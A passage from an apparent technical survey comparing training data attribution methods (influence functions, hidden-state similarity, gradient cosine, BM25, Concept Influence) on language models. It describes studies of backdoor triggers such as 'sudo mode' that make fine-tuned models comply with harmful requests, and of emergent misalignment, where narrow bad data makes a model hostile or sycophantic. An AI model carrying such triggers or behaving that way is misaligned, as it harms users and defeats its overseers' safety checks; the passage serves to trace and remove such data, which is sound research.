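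### Hidden states against influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions mostly fail on these models and that hidden-state similarity works much better. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by training small added matrices, and compared a cosine-like similarity between final-layer states at the last token with three gradient methods: LiSSA, plain gradient products and DataInf. DataInf approximates the inverse Hessian by inverting a separate matrix for each example and averaging the results.

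The comparison used three tasks. In the first, the models trained on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with harmless instructions, and each method had to trace a harmful response to the harmful examples. In the second, each method had to find any training example of the query's class, which was one of five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence or ten types of arithmetic problem. In the third, the training data contained trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that made the model comply with harmful requests, and each method had to find examples with the same trigger as the query.

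The table shows how often, in per cent, the top-ranked example was a right answer. "Best gradient method" is whichever of the three did best in that row.

| Task | Llama-2: hidden states | Llama-2: best gradient method | Mistral: hidden states | Mistral: best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 97.5 | 95.0 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Harmful data, 25% | 97.5 | 52.5 | 98.3 | 35.0 |
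| Harmful data, 8% | 97.7 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 21.2 |
| Emotions | 88.5 | 33.2 | 92.2 | 43.8 |
| Sentence transformations | 100 | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 |
| One trigger | 100 | 73.0 | 100 | 82.0 |
| Three triggers | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 39.0 |
| Five triggers | 100 | 42.6 | 95.7 | 20.0 |

Similarity performed less well further down the list. With 8% harmful data, Mistral's top 20 contained only 16.1% of the harmful examples, about twice what chance would give. On Llama-2, the gradient methods LiSSA and plain gradient products ranked a harmful example first less than 1% of the time, far below the 8% expected by chance. This failure doesn't look random, since the methods consistently favored harmless examples, likely because of large gradients.

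Li and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that damping dominates the Hessian. If the Hessian has low rank, they argue, its damped inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, so influence functions reduce to plain gradient products. This is true along flat directions, but their derivation also requires the curvature to be smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the damped inverse is 0.91, while their approximation gives 10. They also ran LiSSA for only ten steps, whereas Klochkov and Liu recommend 2,000 for a model of this size. The close match between LiSSA and plain gradients is therefore weak evidence of how an accurate inverse would behave.

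The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the gradient methods had low accuracy that varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, while the accuracy of hidden states stayed high. This fits what others have found about gradients late in training.

The third is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.95%, and fine-tuning on harmless data left it at 0.48%, yet both moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13. But an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores.

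The tasks favour similarity methods because the examples counted as correct share a class, a trigger or a harmful character with the query, all of which are visible in the text. A final-layer state that summarises the coming answer should group such examples well whether or not they influenced the model. The compliance rates show that the harmful examples, as a group, did change the model, but for the emotion and arithmetic classes the study only assumes that the most influential examples share the query's class.

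Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models again on only the top-ranked examples. Examples chosen using hidden states gave higher accuracy on emotions and sentence transformations, while all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This test measures a real effect of the data, but it also rewards variety. A method that returns the same outliers for many queries leaves the model with a small, unbalanced training set, even if it scores each outlier correctly.

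### Training an encoder to predict influence

Off-the-shelf embeddings do not necessarily reflect influence, but one can train them to. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with AirRep in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on other examples. They then trained a 30-million-parameter text encoder to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query.

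AirRep scores a subset by taking a weighted average of its members' similarities to the query. The weight on example i is proportional to exp(|φ(q)ᵀφ(zᵢ)|), so a few strong matches count for more than many weak ones.

On four instruction datasets that the encoder hadn't trained on, the average linear datamodeling scores were:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.262 |
| LoGra | 0.185 |
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 0.100 |
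| The same encoder before training | 0.077 |
| Final-layer hidden states | 0.039 |

Hidden states did very well in Li and colleagues' tests but hardly predict the effects of retraining here. The untrained encoder scored 0.268 on a dataset of safe and unsafe answers and less than 0.02 on the other three, so similarity was useful for prediction only where the safety of the answers mattered.

Much of AirRep's lead over LoGra comes from how it combines examples. With a plain average in place of the weights, AirRep scored 0.198, only slightly better than LoGra. It did so with an encoder that never computes a gradient. AirRep was about 80 times as fast as LoGra and needed 1/48 of the storage. If one has to train the encoder from scratch, AirRep catches up with a smaller version of LoGra after about 475,000 examples, or 5.6 hours on one A100. In 24 hours, AirRep can process more than 100 million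 examples, compared with about 2 million for LoGra.

The same encoder also did about as well as the best gradient methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Reusing one encoder is convenient, but AirRep therefore gives identical scores for all of those models and can't explain why two of them answer differently. Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning.

In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) train an encoder to imitate gradient scores rather than the results of retraining. They compute the cosine similarity of gradients for a few thousand examples, using only the small matrices added in fine-tuning, and train the encoder to reproduce the rankings. With a 4-billion-parameter target model, Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra and 18 times as fast as LoGra run on a 1.7-billion-parameter substitute.

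They tested it on two DATE-LM tasks with Pythia-1B. The first was to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000, with and without safe refusals as distractors. It was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be below 0.01 for a random ranking. The second was to find the training examples that express a fact, scored by the share of those examples ranked in the top 50.

| Method | Toxic, with distractors | Toxic, without | Facts |
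|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.349 |
| Hidden states | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.376 |
| Encoder before training | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.279 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.714 | 0.460 |
| DataInf | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.472 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.631 | 0.689 | 0.493 |
| LESS (gradient cosine with Adam's scaling) | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.499 |

Influcoder performed nearly as well as LESS and was much faster. On the fact task, it took 7 seconds plus about 8 minutes of preparation, while LESS took 43 minutes.

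In the toxicity results, DataInf again performed much worse than hidden states, but both methods that compare gradients by cosine outperformed hidden states. The failure that Li and colleagues found may therefore apply to gradient scores that don't correct for length, rather than to gradients in general.

An encoder like this works only on data similar to what it was trained on. When Kachler and colleagues applied one trained on instruction data to ordinary web text, its rank correlation with the gradient scores fell from 0.60 to 0.06. The gradient scores also leave out the inverse Hessian, so even an encoder that matched them perfectly would reproduce their errors.

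### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

Word overlap becomes most practical when the training set is enormous. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, search the full training data of the open OLMo models, which for the largest is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and that no longer match contains.
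2. Keep the stretches that are least likely by chance, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. A response of 460 tokens keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by BM25 against the whole prompt and response.

The first step is fast because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The longest match for any part of the response is therefore next to where that part would fall in the list, so one look-up finds it. An average response takes about 4.5 seconds.

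In one example, OLMo solved a combinatorics competition problem, and the search found one line of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. This match doesn't show that the model learned the step there. Liu and colleagues write that the matched documents should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. The search may match a common phrase to a document that had no effect on the output, and it misses documents the model learned an idea from if their wording differs from the output's.

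Small edits can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other files also contained. OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank on these snippets was therefore 30 to 45 points lower than that of a method that compares sets of code fingerprints.

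## How far the methods agree, and what each one needs

The methods described so far score points A, B and C quite differently. The table lists any setting that a score depends on.

| Method | A | B | C | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | Change in the fitted model when the point is removed |
| Influence function, TRAK, Bayesian influence | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | Effect of a small change in the point's weight, scaled up |
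| Derivative through the run, ten steps | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | The same for one training run |
| RelatIF, TrackStar | 1 | −1 | undefined | Direction of the effect, ignoring its size |
| Gradient inner product at the end | 1 | −1 | 0 | Effect of one small extra step on the point |
| TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley, one step | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | How far the point moved the model in training |
| TracIn, ten steps | 1.83 | −1.50 | 0.67 | The same over a longer run |
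| Datamodel fitted to pairs | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | Effect on training sets of two points |
| Datamodel fitted to all subsets, Data Banzhaf | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.25 | Average effect over all subsets |
| Data Shapley | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.33 | Average effect over all orders of arrival |
| Representer points, λ = 2 | 0.63 | −0.38 | 0.50 | The point's term in a sum that equals the prediction |
| Similarity, inner product | 1 | 1 | 2 | Resemblance to the query |
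| Similarity, cosine | 1 | 1 | 1 | Resemblance, ignoring length |

If the goal is to predict the effect of a removal, the gap between 0.17 and 0.20 is an approximation error that a single Newton step would close. More computation would not remove the other differences, because the methods measure different things. C scores 0 for the effect of removing it from the full dataset, 0.33 if removals from smaller datasets count too, and 0.67 for its contribution to moving the slope from 0 to 1.

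The similarity scores leave out the model's error on each point, y − θx. Multiplying the scores of 1, 1 and 2 by the errors of +1, −1 and 0 gives the gradient inner products, and dividing those by the total curvature of 6 gives the influence scores. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) breaks gradient-based scores down in much the same way, into a signal from the query, a signal from the training example and an interaction between the two, of which similarity keeps only the interaction.

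They also measured how much the choice of question matters in a larger model, a logistic regression trained on 20,000 small pictures of clothing. Its loss has a single minimum, and exact effects can be computed. For each query, they ranked 1,000 training examples in several ways and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Ranking by the effect on the query's loss and by the effect on the model's raw score for the correct class gave a tau of only 0.41. Ranking by the effect of one extra gradient step and by the inverse-Hessian estimate gave a tau of 0.04, even though the model meets the assumptions of influence functions. Yet the top 5% of these last two rankings shared 38% of their examples, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The three-point regression can't show the difference between these two rankings, because with one parameter the Hessian is a single number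 and only rescales the scores.

### Twelve methods on language models

Schoenegger and Roth made the broadest direct comparison so far. They compared twelve methods in four groups:

- **Gradients:** plain gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, gradients with Adam's scaling, and influence functions computed with DataInf.
- **Internal states:** the last token's final-layer state, the average final-layer state, and a summary of the attention patterns.
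- **Embeddings:** two separate text-embedding models with about 8 billion parameters each.
- **Word overlap:** BM25, TF-IDF and Jaccard similarity, which is the share of words that two texts have in common.

They fine-tuned seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on each of five datasets. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. All 35 fine-tuned models used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model. The comparison used 1,000 randomly chosen documents for each model.

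Agreement can mean several things, so they measured three.

**Similarity of representations.** Each method turns a document into a vector. If R₁ and R₂ are the tables of centred vectors that two methods produce, their alignment is

‖R₁ᵀR₂‖² / (‖R₁ᵀR₁‖ · ‖R₂ᵀR₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is 1 if the methods see the same pattern of resemblance among the documents, even if one set of vectors is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. For word overlap, a document's vector lists its scores against the training documents, so the BM25 results don't describe an ordinary BM25 search.

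**Correlation of scores.** For each query, they computed the rank correlation between two methods' scores over all the documents, then averaged over queries.

They measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents a second method ranks higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs. The regression had a single weight, applied to the difference between the two documents' scores under the first method. They tested it on the remaining 20%, where guessing would be right half the time.

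Methods in the same group mostly had similar representations, but their scores were only moderately correlated. Across groups, representations were less alike and scores were weakly correlated, with a negligible correlation between gradients and embeddings. Only methods in the same group consistently predicted each other's pairwise order with an accuracy above 0.75. Across groups, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only between word overlap and embeddings.

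This pattern hardly depended on the model. Schoenegger and Roth describe agreement across groups as depending on the task, but the dataset had little effect overall. Leaving it out of their statistical model of the agreement scores lowered the explained variance by at most 1.4 percentage points. They advise anyone who wants to replace a computationally demanding method with a less demanding one to choose from the same group. Their study doesn't show which group is right, because they didn't retrain any models to check the scores.

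### Similar results from different rankings

Earlier work often found that methods from different groups did about equally well on practical tasks. In the DATE-LM benchmark, for example, Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines were often competitive. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such tasks may only require methods to agree on which of two documents matters more, and that they can do so even when their full rankings are poorly correlated. They propose testing this hypothesis by checking whether pairwise agreement predicts performance on each task.

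The arithmetic makes this explanation doubtful. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so agreement on 75% of pairs means a tau of 0.5, and agreement on 65% means 0.3. The results for pairwise order and rank correlation can differ in this test mainly because the fitted weight may be negative, so a method that reverses another's ranking predicts it perfectly.

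That may explain an odd result within the gradient group, where plain gradients predicted the pairwise order of the DataInf scores well although the two sets of scores had almost no correlation on average. The rankings probably agreed for some queries and were reversed for others. Plain gradients would then be of little use as a substitute for DataInf, because one would have to compute some DataInf scores for each query to know whether to reverse the gradient ranking. Pairwise agreement was also low between methods from different groups, whose similar task results need explaining.

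Another possibility is that different sets of training examples can do the same job. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to decide whether one sentence implies another. Rankings based on gradients and on similarity were only modestly correlated. They then removed the top 50 or 500 training examples for each of 50 test examples, retrained, and measured the average change in the probability of the original prediction:

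| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Implication, 50 removed | Implication, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Similarity, distance | −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Similarity, cosine | −0.07 | −0.43 | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Influence functions | −0.05 | −0.53 | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| Gradient inner product | −0.06 | −0.52 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
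| Gradient cosine | −0.08 | −0.53 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Representer points | −0.11 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.23 |

On the sentiment task, removing 500 examples, or 7% of the data, cut the probability by about half whichever method chose them. If many reviews support the same prediction, two methods can choose different reviews and still have the same effect. The methods differed more on the implication task, where similarity did best when 50 examples were removed and plain gradients did best when 500 were removed.

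Whether a method corrects for vector length can matter more than its group. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used training reviews as queries, cosine similarity between representations always ranked the query itself first, and gradient cosine did so 96% of the time. Inner products of representations did so for only 0.7% of queries, and influence functions for 0.01%, because of the outliers that RelatIF was designed to discount.

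Some of the BERT study's findings may not carry over to newer models. The study found that influence functions ranked examples almost exactly as plain gradients did, and took this as a sign that the Hessian may be unnecessary. But it used a large scaling factor to make LiSSA converge, and with such a factor LiSSA returns little more than the original gradient if it runs for too few steps. Schoenegger and Roth also found much lower correlations between methods than the BERT study did. One reason may be that BERT's last-layer gradients contain the final representation as a factor, which ties gradient scores to similarity scores. LoRA gradients, by contrast, come from matrices throughout the network.

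Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are accurate. In an example from *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), every method traced a generated skateboarding picture to skateboarding photographs. Even image encoders did so, although they compare only the pictures and use no information about the generator.

### What each family requires

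Every method needs the training examples, or at least the candidates to be scored. The table lists what else each one needs. The last column matters when scoring a publisher or a topic by adding up the scores of its individual documents.

| Family | Access | Work before the first query | Work for each further query | Sign shows direction of effect? | What a sum of scores means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
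| Leave-one-out | Training procedure | n + 1 training runs, times the number of seeds | One prediction from each stored model | Yes | A rough guess at a group's effect |
| Datamodels | Training procedure | Thousands of runs | One prediction from each stored model, then a regression | Yes | With the constant, the predicted output for a subset |
| Data Shapley | Training procedure | Often thousands of runs | One prediction from each stored model | Yes | Over all examples, the gain over having no data |
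| MAGIC | Training procedure, with fixed seeds | One run | Three to five times the work of training | Yes | A first-order estimate of a group's effect on that run |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and learning rates | One gradient per example and checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint, plus inner products | Yes | How much a group changed the query during training |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Final weights | Fitting the curvature | One inverse-Hessian product, plus a gradient per example | Yes | A first-order estimate of a group's effect |
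| TRAK, LoGra | Final weights, ideally of several models for TRAK | One compressed gradient per example | One gradient, plus inner products | Yes | A first-order estimate of a group's effect |
| Representer points | Final weights | Refitting the last layer | One forward pass, plus inner products | Yes | Over all examples, the refitted network's output |
| Hidden-state similarity | Final weights | One forward pass per example | One forward pass, plus inner products | No | Nothing definite |
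| Word overlap | Text only | Building an index | One search | No | Nothing definite |

In-Run Data Shapley doesn't fit the table because it scores examples while the model trains.

Retraining looks better when there are many queries. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes, keeping all the retrained models makes it possible to answer a new query without training again, though storing n models takes n times the space. Exact Shapley values take a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models, as *Concept Influence* (2026) says. It says the same of leave-one-out, but training the small networks behind the original datamodels was feasible.

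For methods that use the final weights, running time depends mostly on how much of the network they cover. On a 2015 graphics card, Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per query for influence functions over the top five layers of BERT. Influence functions over the last layer alone took less than 0.01 seconds, and similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds. Storage requirements have also fallen. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stores each document's compressed gradient as the product of two short vectors, which takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Its method builds on LoRIF, which has been used on models with 70 billion parameters.

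### When the model or its data is withheld

Access also limits which questions an analyst can answer. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels. An analyst with access to the training procedure can retrain the model and measure how much an example contributed. An analyst with checkpoints can follow the example's effect through one training run. Someone with only the final weights can measure only how sensitive the finished model is to the example.

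Many companies don't release their models' weights. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could train a substitute model on the same data and use it to compute TRAK scores. They checked the scores against 50 retrained copies of the target model.

| Target | Substitute | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
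| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| | Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Music Transformer, six layers | Same architecture | 1 | 0.458 |
| | Three layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| | Nine layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | Same architecture | 1 | 0.169 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| | GPT-2 with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.104 |

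Zhang and colleagues conclude that substitutes work if the outsider knows the target's architecture family, even if the size is wrong. The ResNet-18 result suggests that knowing the family isn't always enough. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as the target, but it did worse than a plain convolutional network. An outsider who knew only that the target was a ResNet could easily have picked ResNet-18.

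Zhang and colleagues also queried the target and trained substitutes to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation, but this changed the LDS by at most 0.03 and sometimes lowered it. Networks with similar outputs can still have very different gradients.

TRAK can predict the effects of retraining even when the model hasn't been trained on the data. With randomly initialised networks, TRAK scores did better than chance, but representer points did not. For GPT-2, TRAK scores computed before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model. They could therefore be used to choose data before training. The result also suggests that these scores depend more on the text and the pretrained network than on what the model learned in fine-tuning, which would make them poor evidence about why a particular model gave an answer. As Zhang and colleagues point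 out, the LDS can't test this because it averages over retrained models.

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a generated image with the training images, without using the model. If two generators trained on the same data produced the same image, the training images would therefore get the same scores for both.

Missing training data has no comparable workaround. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to it, partly because they expect disclosure laws to spread. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but attribution methods can't score examples that appear only in a summary. A writer with a copy of their own book and a model's weights can compute how the model would respond to a little training on the book, but not how the book ranks against the rest of the data or whether the model trained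 on it at all. A separate field, membership inference, tries to detect from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set.

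## Which methods find the data behind a behaviour

To check whether an attribution method is right, researchers must either test it on a behaviour whose source they already know or change the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Tests are most informative when the responsible examples don't look like the query, because simple text matching can't pass them.

### Training with and without a pattern

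In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the missing sentences presumably made the difference. They then counted how many of each method's ten top-ranked sentences were among those removed.

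Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so that the effects of anything the two share would largely cancel out.

For the largest model, the table compares K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient cosine by the percentage of their top ten results that carried the pattern.

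| Pattern | Example | Queries | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there is" | There are few cars | 69 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Words that need a negation or similar | I'm not playing anymore | 33 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Questions such as "which girls" | Which girls ran? | 191 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 354 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

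K-FAC did best on all four patterns. Gradient cosine was the weakest overall, though it easily beat TrackStar on questions. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but even the best result was poor. At most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both halves of the fact (such as Paris and France) in a mixed corpus, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia.

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives and matched the best method on questions, but did worse on everything else. The perfect score is an artefact of the test, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so BM25 ranks sentences containing the right pronoun first, and the filter counted any sentence with a reflexive pronoun as having the pattern. K-FAC's results also matched the query's wording closely, with 96% of the reflexive sentences it retrieved using the same pronoun.

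The choice of queries may explain some of the low scores. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each pair of models once, with the data in different orders, and chance differences between two runs can change an answer in either direction. For the "there is" quantifiers, filtering turned 69 right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. For reflexives the counts were 354 and 103, and for facts in Wikipedia 261 and 158. The researchers suggest that filtering can help on facts by removing distractors. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw may more easily pick Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But if chance explains many of the changes from wrong to right, it also explains many of the 261 facts that changed from right to wrong, and no method could trace those to the removed sentences.

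### What the other sentences had in common with the query

Most of the other sentences K-FAC retrieved for the grammatical queries were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself", and a sentence with a negation but no "anymore" could support one with both "not" and "anymore".

For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. 22% of the total, mostly overlapping with these, had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. A few sentences shared only the relation, such as "capital of", and had a different answer or no name at all.

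The test counts all of these as misses, but a model may well learn from them. The only way to know is to remove such sentences and retrain, which is what Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

In one study, researchers trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC, with a normalisation like RelatIF's, to score every sentence for its effect on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that show the pattern directly and took the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest as indirect evidence. They then retrained without those 60,000, using the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or 60,000 chosen by BM25. Altogether they trained 270 models with data removed.

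Removing the indirect evidence hurt accuracy on new test pairs more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence also hurt accuracy more than removing BM25's choices did. The effect was specific to each phenomenon, as accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own evidence was removed and 0.3 points when another phenomenon's was.

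The influential sentences mostly resembled the pattern in structure, not vocabulary. For the query "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her", one influential sentence was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him." In the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the indirect evidence met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Its word overlap with the queries was only 15% to 33% higher than that of random sentences.

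This is strong evidence of causation for groups of 60,000 sentences, but not for individual sentences. The new test pairs came from the same templates as the queries, so some models may have lost a preference for those templates rather than a grammatical rule. The drop tended to be largest for phenomena the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31% before any removal.

Whether a sentence counts as indirect evidence also depends on the filter. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was indirect evidence here because the filter required a relative clause in the subject, but Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted it as a direct example of a reflexive. Their low score of 30% for K-FAC on reflexives therefore measures how well it found the pronouns, and may underrate how well it found sentences from which the model learned the pattern.

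### Finding the right examples and changing the model

DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, tests attribution methods on filtering toxic and biased data, tracing facts and choosing training data. The filtering task is the toxicity test that Kachler and colleagues used for Influcoder, with or without safe refusals in the data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three kinds of unsafe data. WildGuard is a language model trained to classify unsafe text.

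| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

For finding unsafe text alone, a classifier is the better choice because it needs no access to the model and can tell a harmful answer from a refusal. Methods based on hidden states worked very well until the data included refusals.

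The ranking changed when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples from the data without refusals and retrained. They compared LESS with hidden-state similarity, WildGuard and another detector, using three models and three sets of prompts. Removing the examples LESS chose gave the lowest rate of fully unsafe answers in all nine combinations. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of prompts, the rate fell from 40.7% before any removal to 22.7% with LESS, 27.3% with WildGuard and 29.3% with hidden-state similarity.

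These figures call for some caution, because removing all 97 unsafe examples in that set gave a rate of 32.0%, which is worse than removing only the 30 examples LESS picked. LESS may have found ordinary conversations that also made the model less safe, or differences of this size may be partly chance. The comparison didn't include random removals, which would settle the question. Still, LESS won nine times out of nine, which suggests that it picked up something about the model that the better detectors missed.

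The factual test shows the same split more sharply. Jiao and colleagues took questions with answers such as "Microsoft" and changed half of the training answers to one specific wrong answer, such as "Google". They then tested whether each method could trace the model's false answers to the altered examples. The changes remove much of the word overlap that helps BM25. For the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25's top 50 results contained 31% of the examples it should have found, compared with 63% for both hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine.

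Yet those two methods had quite different effects when the researchers removed the top ten examples for each altered answer and retrained the model. It still gave the false answers 20.2% of the time after removals based on hidden states, but only 1.0% after removals based on gradient cosine. On the older fact-tracing data of Akyürek and colleagues, BM25's top 50 contained 87% of the supporting sentences and LESS's only 4%. But the model gave the right answer 29% of the time after LESS's top ten examples were removed, compared with 39% after BM25's were removed.

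Chang and colleagues saw the same split between BM25 and TrackStar. The size of each drop is harder to interpret because, in the test with altered answers, Jiao and colleagues chose queries that the model answered falsely every time, and some of those answers would probably change after any retraining. The smallest differences on Pythia-1B were also too small to matter. For example, 12.7% of false answers remained with gradient cosine and 13.3% with hidden states.

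For choosing training data, nobody knows the right examples in advance, so the measure is how well the trained model performs. In one test, each method picked 100,000 of a million web texts for the further training of a one-billion-parameter model:

| Selection method | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.8% | 1× |
| BM25 | 50.3% | 1× |
| Gradient cosine | 50.3% | 11× |
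| Classifier of educational value | 50.6% | 1.07× |

Selecting 10,000 instructions for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with either gradient cosine or LESS gave slightly worse results than the average random selection on all three target tasks. A weighted version of hidden-state similarity did better than random on two tasks and tied on the third. On these results, gradient methods are hard to justify for selecting fine-tuning data. As in the dispute over Shapley values, though, a poor selection doesn't prove that the individual scores were wrong.

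### Searching for a trait instead of an example

To find out why a model has become hostile, a user has to choose a hostile answer as the query, and influence functions may then return training texts related to the answer's incidental details. In one case from *Concept Influence*, the answer recommended a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The training texts that influence functions ranked highest were about legal terms, tax relief and food.

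The method of the same name keeps the influence formula but changes the quantity f. It uses

f = vᵀa(q),

where a(q) holds the model's activations on the query at one layer and v is a direction in those activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". For the same revenge answer, the top data concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Two approximations leave out the gradients. Vector Filter scores a training example by vᵀa(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, so it measures only how strongly the text expresses the trait. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt:

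vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

An example then scores highly only if it shows more of the trait than the model already does. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter, so the two approximations were about 8 and 20 times as fast. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds. The times for Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions exclude fitting the curvature.

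*Concept Influence* tests the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Each of the four datasets was half normal examples and half bad ones: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate the results for misaligned behaviour.

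On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence was the best method for finding the data behind the "evil" trait on all four datasets. Training on the 10% to 20% of examples it ranked highest could produce a more hostile model than training on the full dataset. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

The fast methods were competitive where the bad examples were close to the behaviour being tested, as with the extreme opinions. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, and Projection Difference became less reliable than influence functions. One would expect this if the fast methods detect resemblance. Wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on many of them makes a model behave that way, so a method has to estimate the effect of training to identify them as harmful.

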